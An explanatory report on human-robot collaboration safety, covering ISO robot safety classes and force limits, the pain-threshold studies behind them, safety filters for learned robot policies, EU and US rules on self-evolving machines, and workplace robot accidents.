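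All other robots are Class II. The conditions for Class I apply to what the arm could do without its safety functions, so slowing a fast arm with software does not make it Class I.

The class determines how reliable the safety functions must be. Engineers grade this reliability from performance level a to e, based on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Class I robots need at least level b, which allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous operation. Class II robots generally need level d. Designers previously had to use a prescribed two-channel design to meet level d, but Ferraro and colleagues report that designers can now use a simpler one if the failure rate is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 258 years.

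The required level also depends on the safety function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the standards committee, lists level c as the default for an emergency stop and level d for a protective stop. An integrator can choose a different level but must justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

A safety function can't reach a higher level than its weakest part. For example, if a safe stop requires both the arm's stop (level b) and the gripper's stop (level c), Ferraro and colleagues calculate that the combination reaches level b at most, so an integrator who needs level d cannot get it from a basic Class I arm without further protection.

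### Three ways to share a space

The standard covers three ways for a person and a robot to work in the same space. In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm by hand. The person usually holds an enabling switch in its middle position, and the arm stops if they let go or squeeze hard. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the person, and the arm slows or stops before the person can reach it. In power and force limiting, the arm may touch the person, but only within limits on force and pressure.

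For speed and separation monitoring, the integrator has to calculate a minimum distance between the person and the robot. If both move at constant speed until the robot starts braking, the formula from ISO/TS 15066 is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed toward the robot and v_r the robot's speed toward the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it travels while braking. C allows for a part of the body, such as an outstretched arm, that gets past the sensor before it detects the person. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

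Suppose a person walks toward the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the speed usually assumed when the system does not measure it. The arm moves toward the person at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.3 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
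| Robot while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Reach past the sensor | assumed | 0.85 |
| Errors in position | assumed, 0.10 + 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Total | | 1.86 |

The robot's own movement accounts for only 25 centimetres of the distance. Most of the rest comes from the person's walking and reach, so even a very slow arm would need a wide zone. Slow sensing also adds to the distance, which grows by 26 centimetres if a camera program takes another 0.1 seconds to recognise a person.

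A collision predictor would have to give this arm at least 0.4 seconds of warning, because the arm in the example needs that long to react and stop. SafeDojo's predictor predicts only about that far ahead, which would leave no margin even if it detected every danger as early as possible.

### Where the force and pressure limits come from

When contact is allowed, the limits depend on the body part and the type of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps or presses a body part that cannot move away. In transient contact, the robot strikes the body part briefly and the part can recoil. For most of the body, ISO/TS 15066 allows twice as much force and pressure in transient contact as in quasi-static contact, but it gives no transient limits for the head and face.

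The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz, funded by DGUV, the German social accident insurance organisation. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* describes tests on 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66, including 40 metal workers, at 29 places on the body. A machine pressed a probe against the skin with steadily increasing force until the volunteer felt pain, while a film on the probe measured the pressure.

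The thresholds varied widely between people. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons, and the middle 80 per cent of volunteers ranged from 9 to 26. At the pad of the index finger on the weaker hand, the median was 58 newtons, and the middle 80 per cent ranged from 35 to 102. Men and metal workers tolerated more pressure on average, while age made little difference.

ISO/TS 15066 sets each pressure limit at the 75th percentile of the recorded pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the volunteers would have felt pain at the limit. For the chewing muscle, the limit is 110 newtons per square centimetre, although the median threshold in Mainz was 66.

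This also affects the reasoning behind Class I robots. Ferraro and colleagues write that 50 newtons is below the pain-onset limits for every part of the body in the Mainz study. That force is below the limits in the specification, but more than three times the median force at which volunteers felt pain at the chewing muscle. Ferraro and colleagues also found that the final draft gave the minimum contact area for the force test as 0.5 square centimetres in one place and 1 in another. The smaller area doubles the pressure, from 50 to 100 newtons per square centimetre.

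The Mainz tests used a small metal probe and slow pressing, so they did not cover blunt contact or impacts. ISO took the force limits for blunt contact mainly from earlier literature. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) describes most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as provisional.

Three further studies took place at the Fraunhofer IFF research institute in Magdeburg, with groups of 10 to 40 volunteers. In the clamping tests, an operator turned a hand crank to press a probe against the body, and the volunteer released it with a switch when it began to hurt. In the impact tests, a pendulum weighing about 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms struck the volunteer a little faster each time, up to 1.25 metres per second, until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before the blow.

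The researchers used a metal probe with rounded edges and a larger foam-covered one to measure pressure limits and force limits separately. An earlier stage had produced limits for 21 body parts, according to DGUV (2018). Physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions, so the Fraunhofer studies cannot confirm a limit for that muscle.

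### Whether the onset of pain is the right limit

Pain onset is a practical limit because researchers can measure it without injuring anyone. Behrens and Pliske report that pain began at forces well below those that could cause severe injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should leave a safety margin.

Critics consider this margin too large. During the Fraunhofer impact tests, Demaitre (2016), in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research*, reported the view that pain onset is an unsuitable limit because it restricts the robot's force and pressure too much. The limit also restricts speed because the permitted impact speed is proportional to the permitted force. Raising the force limit by 50 per cent would allow an arm to move 50 per cent faster but would more than double the impact energy.

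One alternative is to set the limit between the onset of pain and the most pain a person can bear. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact Situations* measured both and also checked for skin injuries and lasting pain. At the first point tested, volunteers reported pain onset at 6 to 127 newtons per square centimetre, a twentyfold range. A single limit for everyone will therefore be painful for some people and unnecessarily strict for others.

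The Mainz study offers some evidence against relaxing the limits. DGUV reports that 10 of the 100 volunteers developed small bruises, 16 in total across 12,047 measurements, even though the tests ended when pain began. All the bruises appeared in the second round of measurements or later, which suggests that repeated contact at the same place could contribute to bruising. DGUV also warns that the results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

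Later samples were not always broader. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety in worker-robot collaborative operations*, from Kyung Hee University in South Korea, tested impacts at two places on the body in 37 adults aged 19 to 32. Volunteers in all these experiments also knew that contact was coming and could stop the test, unlike a worker whom a robot hits by surprise.

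The present limits do not prevent pain in most people and have not been tested on the people most likely to be hurt, which weakens the claim that they are too strict. But pain is different from injury, and a blunt impact that briefly hurts may be acceptable if it happens rarely. Deciding whether it is acceptable requires better measurements and a judgement about what workers should have to tolerate.

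### From a force limit to a permitted speed

An integrator can turn a force limit into a speed limit with the spring formula used earlier for impacts. The body part is now the spring, and ISO/TS 15066 assumes that it absorbs all the energy:

½μv² = F²/(2k), so v = F/√(μk)

Here F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part and v is the speed of the robot relative to it. The reduced mass μ combines the mass of the robot, m_R, with that of the body part, m_H:

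μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H)

The specification calculates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of the gripper and its load. An arm with 10 kilograms of moving parts and an empty 1-kilogram gripper therefore has an effective mass of 6 kilograms.

For the hand, the specification gives a clamping limit of 140 newtons, which doubles to 280 for a brief impact. It gives the hand a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, or 75,000 newtons per metre. The reduced mass is 6 × 0.6/6.6 = 0.545 kilograms, and the permitted speed is

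v = 280/√(0.545 × 75,000) = 1.38 metres per second

The same arm has to move more slowly if it could hit the chest.

| Body part | Transient force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.38 m/s |
| Forearm | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.31 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.78 m/s |

The chest is softer than the hand and has the same force limit, but it is much heavier and recoils less easily. A robot moving at the same speed therefore transfers more energy to the chest.

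A hand in free air is so light that the robot's mass hardly affects the permitted speed. Doubling the robot's effective mass from 6 to 12 kilograms reduces that speed only from 1.38 to 1.35 metres per second. If the hand is resting on a table and cannot recoil, the reduced mass is the robot's full 6 kilograms, and an impact at 1.38 metres per second would produce about 930 newtons. The arm would have to slow to 0.42 metres per second to keep the peak to 280 newtons, and any force that continued after the impact would have to stay below 140 newtons.

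The formula gives only an estimate, because flesh stiffens as it compresses and the formula leaves out any additional push from the motors. Integrators therefore also measure force and pressure on the finished installation, using an instrument with springs and padding that imitate the body part.

### Why a sharp tool needs a lower speed

The force limit applies only if the contact area is large enough. Behrens and Pliske express the permitted force for a contact area A as

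F(A) = pA for small areas, up to a maximum of F_max

where p is the pressure limit and F_max is the force limit. For the back of the weaker hand, ISO/TS 15066 allows 190 newtons per square centimetre in clamping and 380 in a brief impact. The pressure limit is therefore the stricter one when the area is smaller than 280/380 = 0.74 square centimetres.

If the gripper holds a screwdriver whose tip has an area of 0.1 square centimetres, the permitted force is 380 × 0.1 = 38 newtons. The same calculation as before then gives a speed of 0.19 metres per second instead of 1.38. For a tip of one square millimetre, the permitted force is 3.8 newtons and the speed is about 2 centimetres per second.

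Even these speeds may not be safe if the robot holds a sharp tool. The volunteers felt a probe 14 millimetres wide with rounded edges, and a sharp point, such as the tip of a screwdriver, can pierce the skin at a force that would be harmless from a blunt one. An integrator should cover the point, choose a different tool or keep people away.

### What happens when the policy changes

An integrator validates contact for a particular tool, part and motion. A learned policy can produce a different path whenever the scene changes, and retraining can change its behaviour in every scene. Since ISO includes the task program in the definition of a robot application, it is hard to treat a robot running a new policy as the same application.

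Small changes in a robot's behaviour can greatly increase the force or pressure of a collision. Suppose the integrator approved a movement at 1 metre per second through open space, where hitting a hand would produce about 200 newtons. After retraining, the arm takes a shorter route just above the table. If it pins a hand against the table at the same speed, the formula gives about 670 newtons. Or the robot might learn to hold a connector by its housing with the metal pins facing outward, which could make the pressure many times higher at the same speed.

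Faster movement also increases the required separation distance. If an updated policy moves the arm in the earlier example at 2 metres per second instead of 1, and the brakes slow it at the same rate, stopping takes 0.6 seconds and the required distance grows from 1.86 to 2.89 metres. A scanner still set for the old policy would let a person come about a metre too close.

Repeating the tests after every update is realistic if updates are rare. It would have been impossible for Google's grasping arms, which received a new policy every 10 minutes. If people can reach the moving arms at Longcheer, where one update goes to every robot, repeating the tests there would also take considerable work.

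An integrator could instead use safety-rated functions to set speed and position limits that no policy can exceed, and validate the arm by testing the worst contact those limits allow, with the most dangerous tool and part. The policy could then change freely within the limits. The arm would be slower, because its speed would have to be safe for the worst contact, which might be a hand pinned against the table, even if the policy almost never moves there. Separate speed limits for different zones would recover some of the lost time. But speed and position limits do not control which way a part is facing, so a sharp part would still need a cover or a gripper that hides its edges.

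### Why research force caps do not meet the standard

The force caps in the research systems described earlier cannot serve as these safety-rated functions, even when they work well. A safety-rated function must be designed so that faults in its control program or sensors are either very unlikely or stop the robot. HIL-SERL's clipping runs in a single control program, and no second system checks its calculations. SHaRe-RL's limit depends on correct readings from the wrist sensor.

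An engineer would need about 6.8 million hours without a dangerous failure to show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of such failures is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is roughly 700 times the experience that Google's waste-sorting robots collected in two years. Manufacturers therefore also rely on known component failure rates, duplicate channels and automatic fault checks.

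A robot arm with safety-rated limits also needs the lower, uncertified force caps used in research to protect the parts it handles. An arm that stays below the 140-newton clamping limit for a hand could still break every plastic gear in Rah and Oh's simulations. If the lower cap fails, the certified limit still protects the person.

### How EU and US rules treat robots that learn

The United States has adopted both parts of the ISO standard as R15.06-2025, according to A3, the robotics industry association that publishes the US version. The Robot Report's *Updated ANSI/A3 standards address industrial robot safety* (2025) dates its publication to September 2025. ANSI's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2025) now also includes a third part, developed in the United States, for companies that use robot cells.

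According to IBF Solutions, European Union authorities have presumed since 7 September 2026 that a robot built to the 2025 edition meets the Machinery Directive requirements which that edition covers. But a new Machinery Regulation, which contains rules for machines that learn, replaces the directive on 20 January 2027.

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, the new EU regulation requires an outside body to assess "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", so the manufacturer can't certify them itself. An example would be a learned program that detects people and stops the arm. A policy that only moves parts, with fixed safety functions beneath it, would not normally be such a component.

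Other rules apply to the control system of any machine with self-evolving behaviour that is designed to work with some autonomy:

- It must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space".
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.
- If software makes safety decisions, the machine must be able to record data on them, and the data must be kept for a year.

The European Union forbids changing any machine's settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. A robot's policy may therefore learn a new way to insert a plug but may not raise the speed limit that protects the person beside the robot. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from the ways the machine is intended to change over its lifetime.

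The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) interprets it broadly, to include models that learned before sale and no longer change. Intertek sells testing services and would benefit from this reading. The regulation's references to a learning phase and to changes over the machine's lifetime fit a narrower reading better but do not settle the question. The answer could decide whether a company that trains a person detector once and then freezes it needs an outside assessment.

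Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), most of the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The existing rules on learning machines still take effect in January 2027; IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists no change to that date.

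The amendment also clarified which AI systems count as safety components under the AI Act. Systems that only improve performance or convenience do not count, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A box-packing policy that could injure someone by moving the arm too fast might therefore count. The manufacturer would have a stronger case that it does not if separate safety-rated functions kept the arm harmless whatever the policy did.

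The Commission is writing a guide to the Machinery Regulation. In October 2026, its editorial group had not fully agreed on the part about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Experts approved four other chapters on 5 November. One covers the safety of control systems, but it includes only the points on outside interference and software records, not the one on learning.

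## Learned policies that work close to people

Under the ISO standard, an arm may share space with a person if it stops before contact or touches the person gently enough. Researchers have built both options into safety filters for learned policies. A filter for fixed obstacles can rely on one map of the workcell, but a person may move before the arm stops, so the filter has to allow for every position the person could reach in that time.

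### Stopping before a person can reach the arm

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, designed a filter that allows any movement as long as the arm can still stop in time. They tested it on a simulated six-jointed arm. Five times a second, the policy chooses a goal for the joint angles. The filter checks the movement toward that goal 250 times a second, so one cycle lasts 4 milliseconds:

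1. The filter takes the next 4 milliseconds of the planned movement and adds a stopping manoeuvre, in which the arm brakes to a standstill along the same path.
2. From the measured positions of the person's joints, it calculates everywhere each body part could be until the arm has stopped.
3. It encloses the body parts and the arm's links in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, and checks whether any arm capsule could overlap a body capsule before the arm stops.
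4. If there is no overlap, the arm carries out the 4 milliseconds of movement, and the filter keeps the new stopping manoeuvre in reserve. Otherwise the arm starts the stopping manoeuvre that the filter verified in the previous cycle.

The arm can resume as soon as a later check succeeds.

At the arm's top joint speed of 2 radians per second, stopping takes about 0.225 seconds. The filter allows for a person moving at up to 2 metres per second, who could cover 45 centimetres in that time. The arm can keep its full speed only while everyone is at least that far from the space it would sweep through while braking. This distance is much shorter than the 1.86 metres in the earlier ISO example, partly because the filter tracks the person's arms and needs no allowance for an undetected reach.

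The proof of safety works by induction. The arm starts at rest and then moves only if a verified stop follows the movement, so it always has a safe way to stop. This holds under four assumptions:

- No part of the person's body moves faster than 2 metres per second.
- The system measures the person's joints to within a known error.
- The arm follows its planned path exactly, or the filter enlarges the capsules to cover the deviation.
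- The arm is stationary at the start.

A person can still walk into the stopped arm, which the proof counts as safe.

### What the filter cost in simulation

In the simulation, a recorded person walked up to the table and worked with a wrench. When the arm had to reach random targets, the unfiltered arm hit the person in about 20 per cent of attempts, while the filtered arm never hit them while moving. Both policies eventually reached about 65 per cent of the targets, although the unfiltered one learned slightly faster. With the filter, about 10 per cent of attempts ended when the person walked into the stopped arm. The other 25 per cent ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way to the target.

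When the person stood in the direct path, the filter helped the policy learn. Without it, the arm collided in almost every attempt during the first half of training, and each collision ended the attempt. The unfiltered policy never learned to reach the target, while the filtered one learned to go around the person. Thumm and Althoff also tried a large penalty for collisions, but it did not improve the unfiltered policy. These results all come from a single recorded movement, with some variation in its position and starting time.

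### Reducing unnecessary stops

Because the filter is designed for the worst case, it also stops the arm for people who would not have come close. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the filter intervened in 2.5 per cent of a trained policy's steps in a simulated reaching task, or ten times in a 400-step attempt.

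A penalty for interventions was hard to tune. In a simpler navigation task, deducting 0.01 points per intervention had no effect. Deducting 0.1 made the policy prioritize avoiding interventions over everything else, and it performed the task much worse.

The program instead checks each of the policy's actions in advance, along with the stop that would follow it. If the check fails, the program can draw random actions until one passes, or shift the target to a nearby point that the arm can reach safely. Either method reduced interventions to about 0.25 per cent of steps. Random replacement did not reduce performance in the reaching task, and shifting the target reduced it slightly. The original filter still runs, so a badly chosen replacement may waste time but does not remove the protection.

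Random replacement worked less well in the navigation tasks, where the program often found no action that passed. Thumm and colleagues also ran the policies on a real arm near a person. They report smoother movement and fewer interventions but give no counts.

### Allowing contact below an energy limit

A robot cannot hand someone a tool if its filter always stops it before contact. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) therefore adds a contact mode to the filter in a set of eight simulated tasks. In this mode, the arm slows to 5 millimetres per second before it can touch the person. The contact is painless, but the last 5 centimetres of a handover take 10 seconds at that speed.

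Thumm and colleagues trained policies on six of the tasks. The policies learned to reach a target and to pick and place objects, and had some success at lifting a board with a person and handing over an object. They failed at taking an object from a person and at stacking blocks with a person. The researchers attribute these failures to difficult manipulation and complex human movement. They did not train the same policies without the filter, so it is unknown how much the filter contributed to the failures.

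A later version, SARA shield, limits the arm's energy instead of slowing it almost to a stop. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), the filter checks whether a contact could trap part of the body against a table or between two links of the arm. It rules out trapping if, for example, the gap is wider than the body part. If contact is possible, the arm may continue only if its kinetic energy would be below a limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact.

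| Body part | Blunt surface, trapped or free | Edge, body part trapped | Edge, body part free to recoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |
| Upper arm | 1.5 J | 0.02 J | 0.2 J |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.02 J | 0.2 J |
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.02 J | 0.11 J |

The test arm had an effective mass of about 4.3 kilograms at the contact point. With an edged tool, it could therefore approach a free hand at no more than about 0.42 metres per second and a hand it might trap at no more than 0.10.

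Some of the limits look inconsistent. A wedge-shaped tool is allowed to strike a free hand with 2 joules, four times the limit for a blunt surface. The blunt limits come from the draft ISO standard, while the wedge limit comes from skin-injury experiments that used animal dewclaws in place of human skin. An impact within the wedge limit might still hurt without breaking the skin.

To measure how much safety rules slow the arm, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the arm's workspace. They then simulated how far the arm would get along its path under different rules, compared with an arm with no safety limits.

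| Rule | Share of the unrestricted path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment, as in the 2022 filter | 59.2% |
| Energy limit, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| Energy limit that depends on the type of contact | 92.6% |

In tests on a real arm following a fixed pick-and-place path, the full version completed 93.7 per cent and the stop-only filter completed 55.9 per cent. A learned policy might approach people more often, which would slow the arm more.

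The researchers also had the arm strike a force-measuring device 100 times, with settings for five body parts and four tool shapes. No impact exceeded its limit. However, they gave the filter the imaginary body part's position, so these tests did not cover tracking errors. The filter limits only the initial impact. A separate force sensor on the end effector detected continued pressing and triggered a response within 100 milliseconds.

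### Tracking people with cameras

SARA shield's physical tests used a motion-capture system, which is impractical in most workplaces. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, replaced it with cameras and a learned model that predicts the positions of 13 of the person's joints over the next 0.4 seconds. The filter draws a sphere around each predicted position, with radius

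r = α√λ

Here √λ is the model's estimate of its error, as a standard deviation in the most uncertain direction. The researchers chose the multiplier α using a method called conformal prediction. They ran the model on recorded movements that it had not trained on and set α so that the spheres contained 99.99 per cent of the true positions. If the estimated error is 2 centimetres and α is 6, the radius is 12 centimetres.

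The predicted regions had a median volume of 0.09 cubic metres, compared with 0.69 for regions that allow for movement at 2 metres per second in every direction. The smaller regions let the arm work much closer to people, but a joint was outside its predicted region about once in 6,000 cases, compared with once in 200,000 for the larger regions.

A failed prediction is dangerous only if the arm then hits the person. To estimate how often this would happen, Thumm and colleagues placed the failed predictions at random around a simulated robot. They calculated a rate of at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, with 99.999 per cent confidence. This is just below the limit of 10⁻⁶ for performance level d, the reliability that ISO generally requires for such robots.

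The result depends heavily on the test conditions. The test movements came from one person, and the researchers removed any faster than 2 metres per second. The simulated person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. Someone there for 23 minutes per hour would face roughly ten times the risk and exceed the ceiling. The researchers also say that a low failure rate is not enough for certification, because their system has no backup if the camera or computer fails.

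When the filter detects camera images or movements unlike those in its training data, it reuses an earlier prediction for up to 0.4 seconds instead of stopping the robot immediately. This reduced interruptions by 24 per cent in tests on recorded data, but the 99.99 per cent calibration does not cover reused predictions. Processing an image takes about 66 milliseconds, during which a person moving at 2 metres per second travels 13 centimetres. In physical trials with a Franka arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it, but the number of trials was not reported.

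### Picking small objects from a person's palm

A robot that takes a screw from someone's palm will probably touch the hand. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a UR3e arm to do this gently. The policy receives the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position, and chooses the gripper's next small movement. It learned in simulation, where a flat half-kilogram plate stood in for the hand.

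The policy earns 500 points for reaching the object. Other terms reward smooth movement and smaller steps near the hand. During contact, it also receives a force term:

r = 2 × (50 − F)

F is the force in newtons at right angles to the palm, and 50 newtons is the researchers' threshold for discomfort. A 10-newton contact earns 80 points. A 60-newton contact loses 20 but still leaves the policy 480 points ahead.

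Without a force term in the reward, the simulated arm exceeded 50 newtons in 52 per cent of attempts. Adding the term at half its final weight reduced this to 13 per cent, and the complete reward reduced it to 0.2 per cent. The final policy succeeded in 87 per cent of attempts, compared with 33 and 56 per cent for two methods that use a cost budget instead.

For the physical trials, Mulkana and colleagues added a safety layer that limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules. Every 4 milliseconds, it checks the commanded speed and reduces it if necessary without changing the direction. With the 0.93 kilograms that they use for the gripper's mass, the top speed is

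v = √(2 × 0.30 / 0.93) = 0.80 metres per second

They state that this keeps the force below 50 newtons, but the calculation used earlier for ISO limits gives higher forces. With the ISO stiffness for a hand, an impact at 0.80 metres per second produces about 133 newtons if the hand can recoil and 212 if it rests on a table. To keep the force below 50 newtons when the hand rests on a table, the speed could be no more than 0.19 metres per second. The true limit would be lower still, because the 0.93-kilogram mass excludes the moving arm behind the gripper.

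Twelve healthy participants then held out five different objects in two positions on the palm, with three trials for each combination, for a total of 360 trials. A sensor in the robot's wrist measured the force 250 times a second. The peak force was below 10 newtons in every trial and below 7 newtons in 95 per cent of them. Cylinders and screws produced the highest forces and cubes the lowest.

The safety layer probably did little to keep these contacts gentle. By the same impact formula, a peak of 10 newtons on a free hand corresponds to a speed of about 6 centimetres per second, far below the layer's limit, so the policy had most likely learned to slow down near the hand. The sensor may also have missed part of some peaks, because it took a reading every 4 milliseconds and an impact on a hand this stiff lasts only about 7 milliseconds.

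The participants also helped. Mulkana and colleagues had asked them to be cautious, and some adjusted their hands so that the robot could pick up the object. In a separate test of 30 reaching movements, the gripper ended up within a centimetre of its target only half the time, and the average vertical error was 4.2 centimetres. A person who was distracted or could not move their hand might experience higher forces. The researchers don't report how many of the 360 pickups succeeded, and their statistical comparisons of objects and positions match a sample of eight participants, not twelve.

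### Dressing a person with a force limit

When a robot helps a person with disabilities get dressed, contact lasts much longer than in a handover, and the sleeve hides the person's arm. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines two learned models for this task. The first is a policy that works from camera images and was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, with a variety of body sizes, postures and garments.

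Simulators do not accurately reproduce how hard a garment pulls on a body, so Sun and colleagues trained the second model on real-world data to predict the force an action would cause. While the robot works, a program looks for an action that continues the dressing and keeps the predicted force within a limit. Suppose the limit is 5 newtons and the policy proposes pulling the sleeve 3 centimetres along the forearm. If the model predicts 8 newtons, the program has to find another action, such as a shorter pull or one in a different direction.

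The force limit therefore acts on each movement, whereas the palm-picking policy's threshold affects only its training. A carer could in principle set a lower limit for someone with fragile skin without retraining the policy. But the limit is only as reliable as the force prediction. If a cuff catches on a thumb in a way missing from the training data, the model may predict 4 newtons for a pull that produces 15. A separate stop based on measured force could end that pull.

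Mulkana and colleagues argue that models of force transmitted through clothing do not transfer well to precise, direct contact. The palm-picking robot would need its own force model to use the same method.

### When tracking fails or a person moves too fast

The systems differ in how they locate the person and in which movements they can cope with.

| System | How it locates the person | What it assumes about the person's movement |
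|---|---|---|
| 2022 stopping filter | Known body positions in simulation | No faster than 2 m/s |
| SARA shield | Motion capture with a known error and delay | No faster than 1.6 m/s; no active movement into a harmful contact |
| Camera-based filter | Cameras and a learned prediction | Similar to the recorded movements; one person present |
| Palm-picking arm | Position of the hand and object | Hand held out for the robot |
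| Dressing robot | Camera images, supplemented by force | Forces similar to those in the real-world data |

A hand that moves faster than assumed can reach the arm before the arm stops. In the earlier example, the stopping filter starts to brake when a hand is 45 centimetres away. A hand moving at 4 metres per second covers that distance in 0.11 seconds, and the joint is then still turning at half its original speed. A point on the arm half a metre from the joint's axis is moving at 0.5 metres per second at that moment.

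SARA shield can also underestimate the energy of an impact when the arm is moving at a permitted speed. It allows for a person moving at 1.6 metres per second when it calculates where they could be, but ignores that movement when it calculates impact energy. If an arm moving at 0.48 metres per second meets a hand coming towards it at 1.6, their relative speed is 2.08 metres per second, and the impact energy is about 19 times what it would be with a stationary hand.

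If a tracking system fails to detect someone, a filter that checks only detected body parts will not keep the arm away from that person. The camera-based filter treats an empty image as suspicious, but that does not help if it detects one person and overlooks a second. A light curtain does not need to recognise a body. Thumm and Althoff note that their filter could use one, although the arm would then have to move more cautiously. The palm-picking robot's speed limit does not depend on detecting a person either, because it applies wherever the hand is.

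General-purpose image models are not yet a reliable replacement for dedicated tracking. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested whether three such models could recognise if a robot was safe, in contact or about to collide. The best model scored 56 per cent on a measure that averages performance across these categories.

People may also change their behaviour as they get used to a robot. According to *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026), this can invalidate a learned policy and the statistical guarantee of its filter at the same time. A worker who has seen the arm stop every time may start reaching past it faster and more often, so the calibration recordings would no longer represent that worker's movements.

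## Incidents in which safeguards fell short

Most recorded robot injuries involve machines that repeat a fixed program, since few learned policies had left the laboratory when the injuries happened. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers to report work injuries that lead to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital stay. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and injured 66 people, who most often lost fingers or broke bones in the head or torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, typically broken legs or feet.

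US records contain 41 robot-related deaths at work from 1992 to 2017, about three every two years. Stationary robots accounted for 83 per cent of them. In 78 per cent of the cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the person, often during maintenance.

These numbers are small compared with the number of robots. OSHA cites an industry estimate of more than 2 million robots in workplaces worldwide at the end of 2018, with more than 40,000 installed in the United States that year. But fences keep people away from many industrial robots, so a low accident rate does not show that contact with one causes only minor injuries. The injury reports also leave out bruises, near misses and accidents in states that run their own safety programmes.

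The published totals classify accidents by type of robot, not by what controlled it, so they cannot show whether learned policies have caused any injuries, or how many. Learned policies have, however, worn down gripper fingers at Google, repeatedly driven PAMY2 into a joint limit, and crushed a plastic bottle that a researcher was holding. AgiBot's engineers had to fix sensor misreadings that had led to robot collisions at Longcheer. The detailed evidence on injuries to people comes from older kinds of robot.

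### Inside the fence when the robot moved

Factories usually put a strong robot behind a fence. The gate often has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. Before repairing the robot, a worker is also supposed to lock it out, which means switching off its power and fitting a padlock so nobody can switch it back on.

OSHA's *Robotics*, a guide to hazards, describes a 1984 case in which a worker entered a robot's working range to do maintenance. The back of the robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole, and the worker later died. The robot served a die-casting machine in Michigan, and federal investigators concluded that the worker had got past a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor.

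A pole of this kind keeps the arm from swinging too far, whether or not anyone is there. In this incident, the robot pressed the worker against the pole. Without the pole, the worker might have been able to recoil.

The back of an arm can also be more dangerous than the gripper. Suppose a motor turns the arm with 1,000 newton-metres of torque. A gripper 2 metres from the axis pushes with 500 newtons, but a rear end half a metre from the axis pushes with 2,000. The rear end moves at a quarter of the gripper's speed, so it may look less threatening. A workspace boundary that applies only to the gripper would not have kept the rear end away from the worker.

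In June 2016, a robot killed Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. The assembly line had stopped, and Elsea and three colleagues entered a robotic station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. OSHA found that the company had not used the lockout procedures that prevent machinery from starting during repairs, and proposed about $2.5 million in fines for Ajin and two staffing agencies. Ajin pleaded guilty in 2020 to a criminal violation of the lockout rules.

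A robot that has stopped because of a sensor fault may still have power and be waiting for a signal. If the sensor detects parts, wiping it clean or nudging a part into place can trigger that signal and start the robot. Lockout prevents this because the motors have no power.

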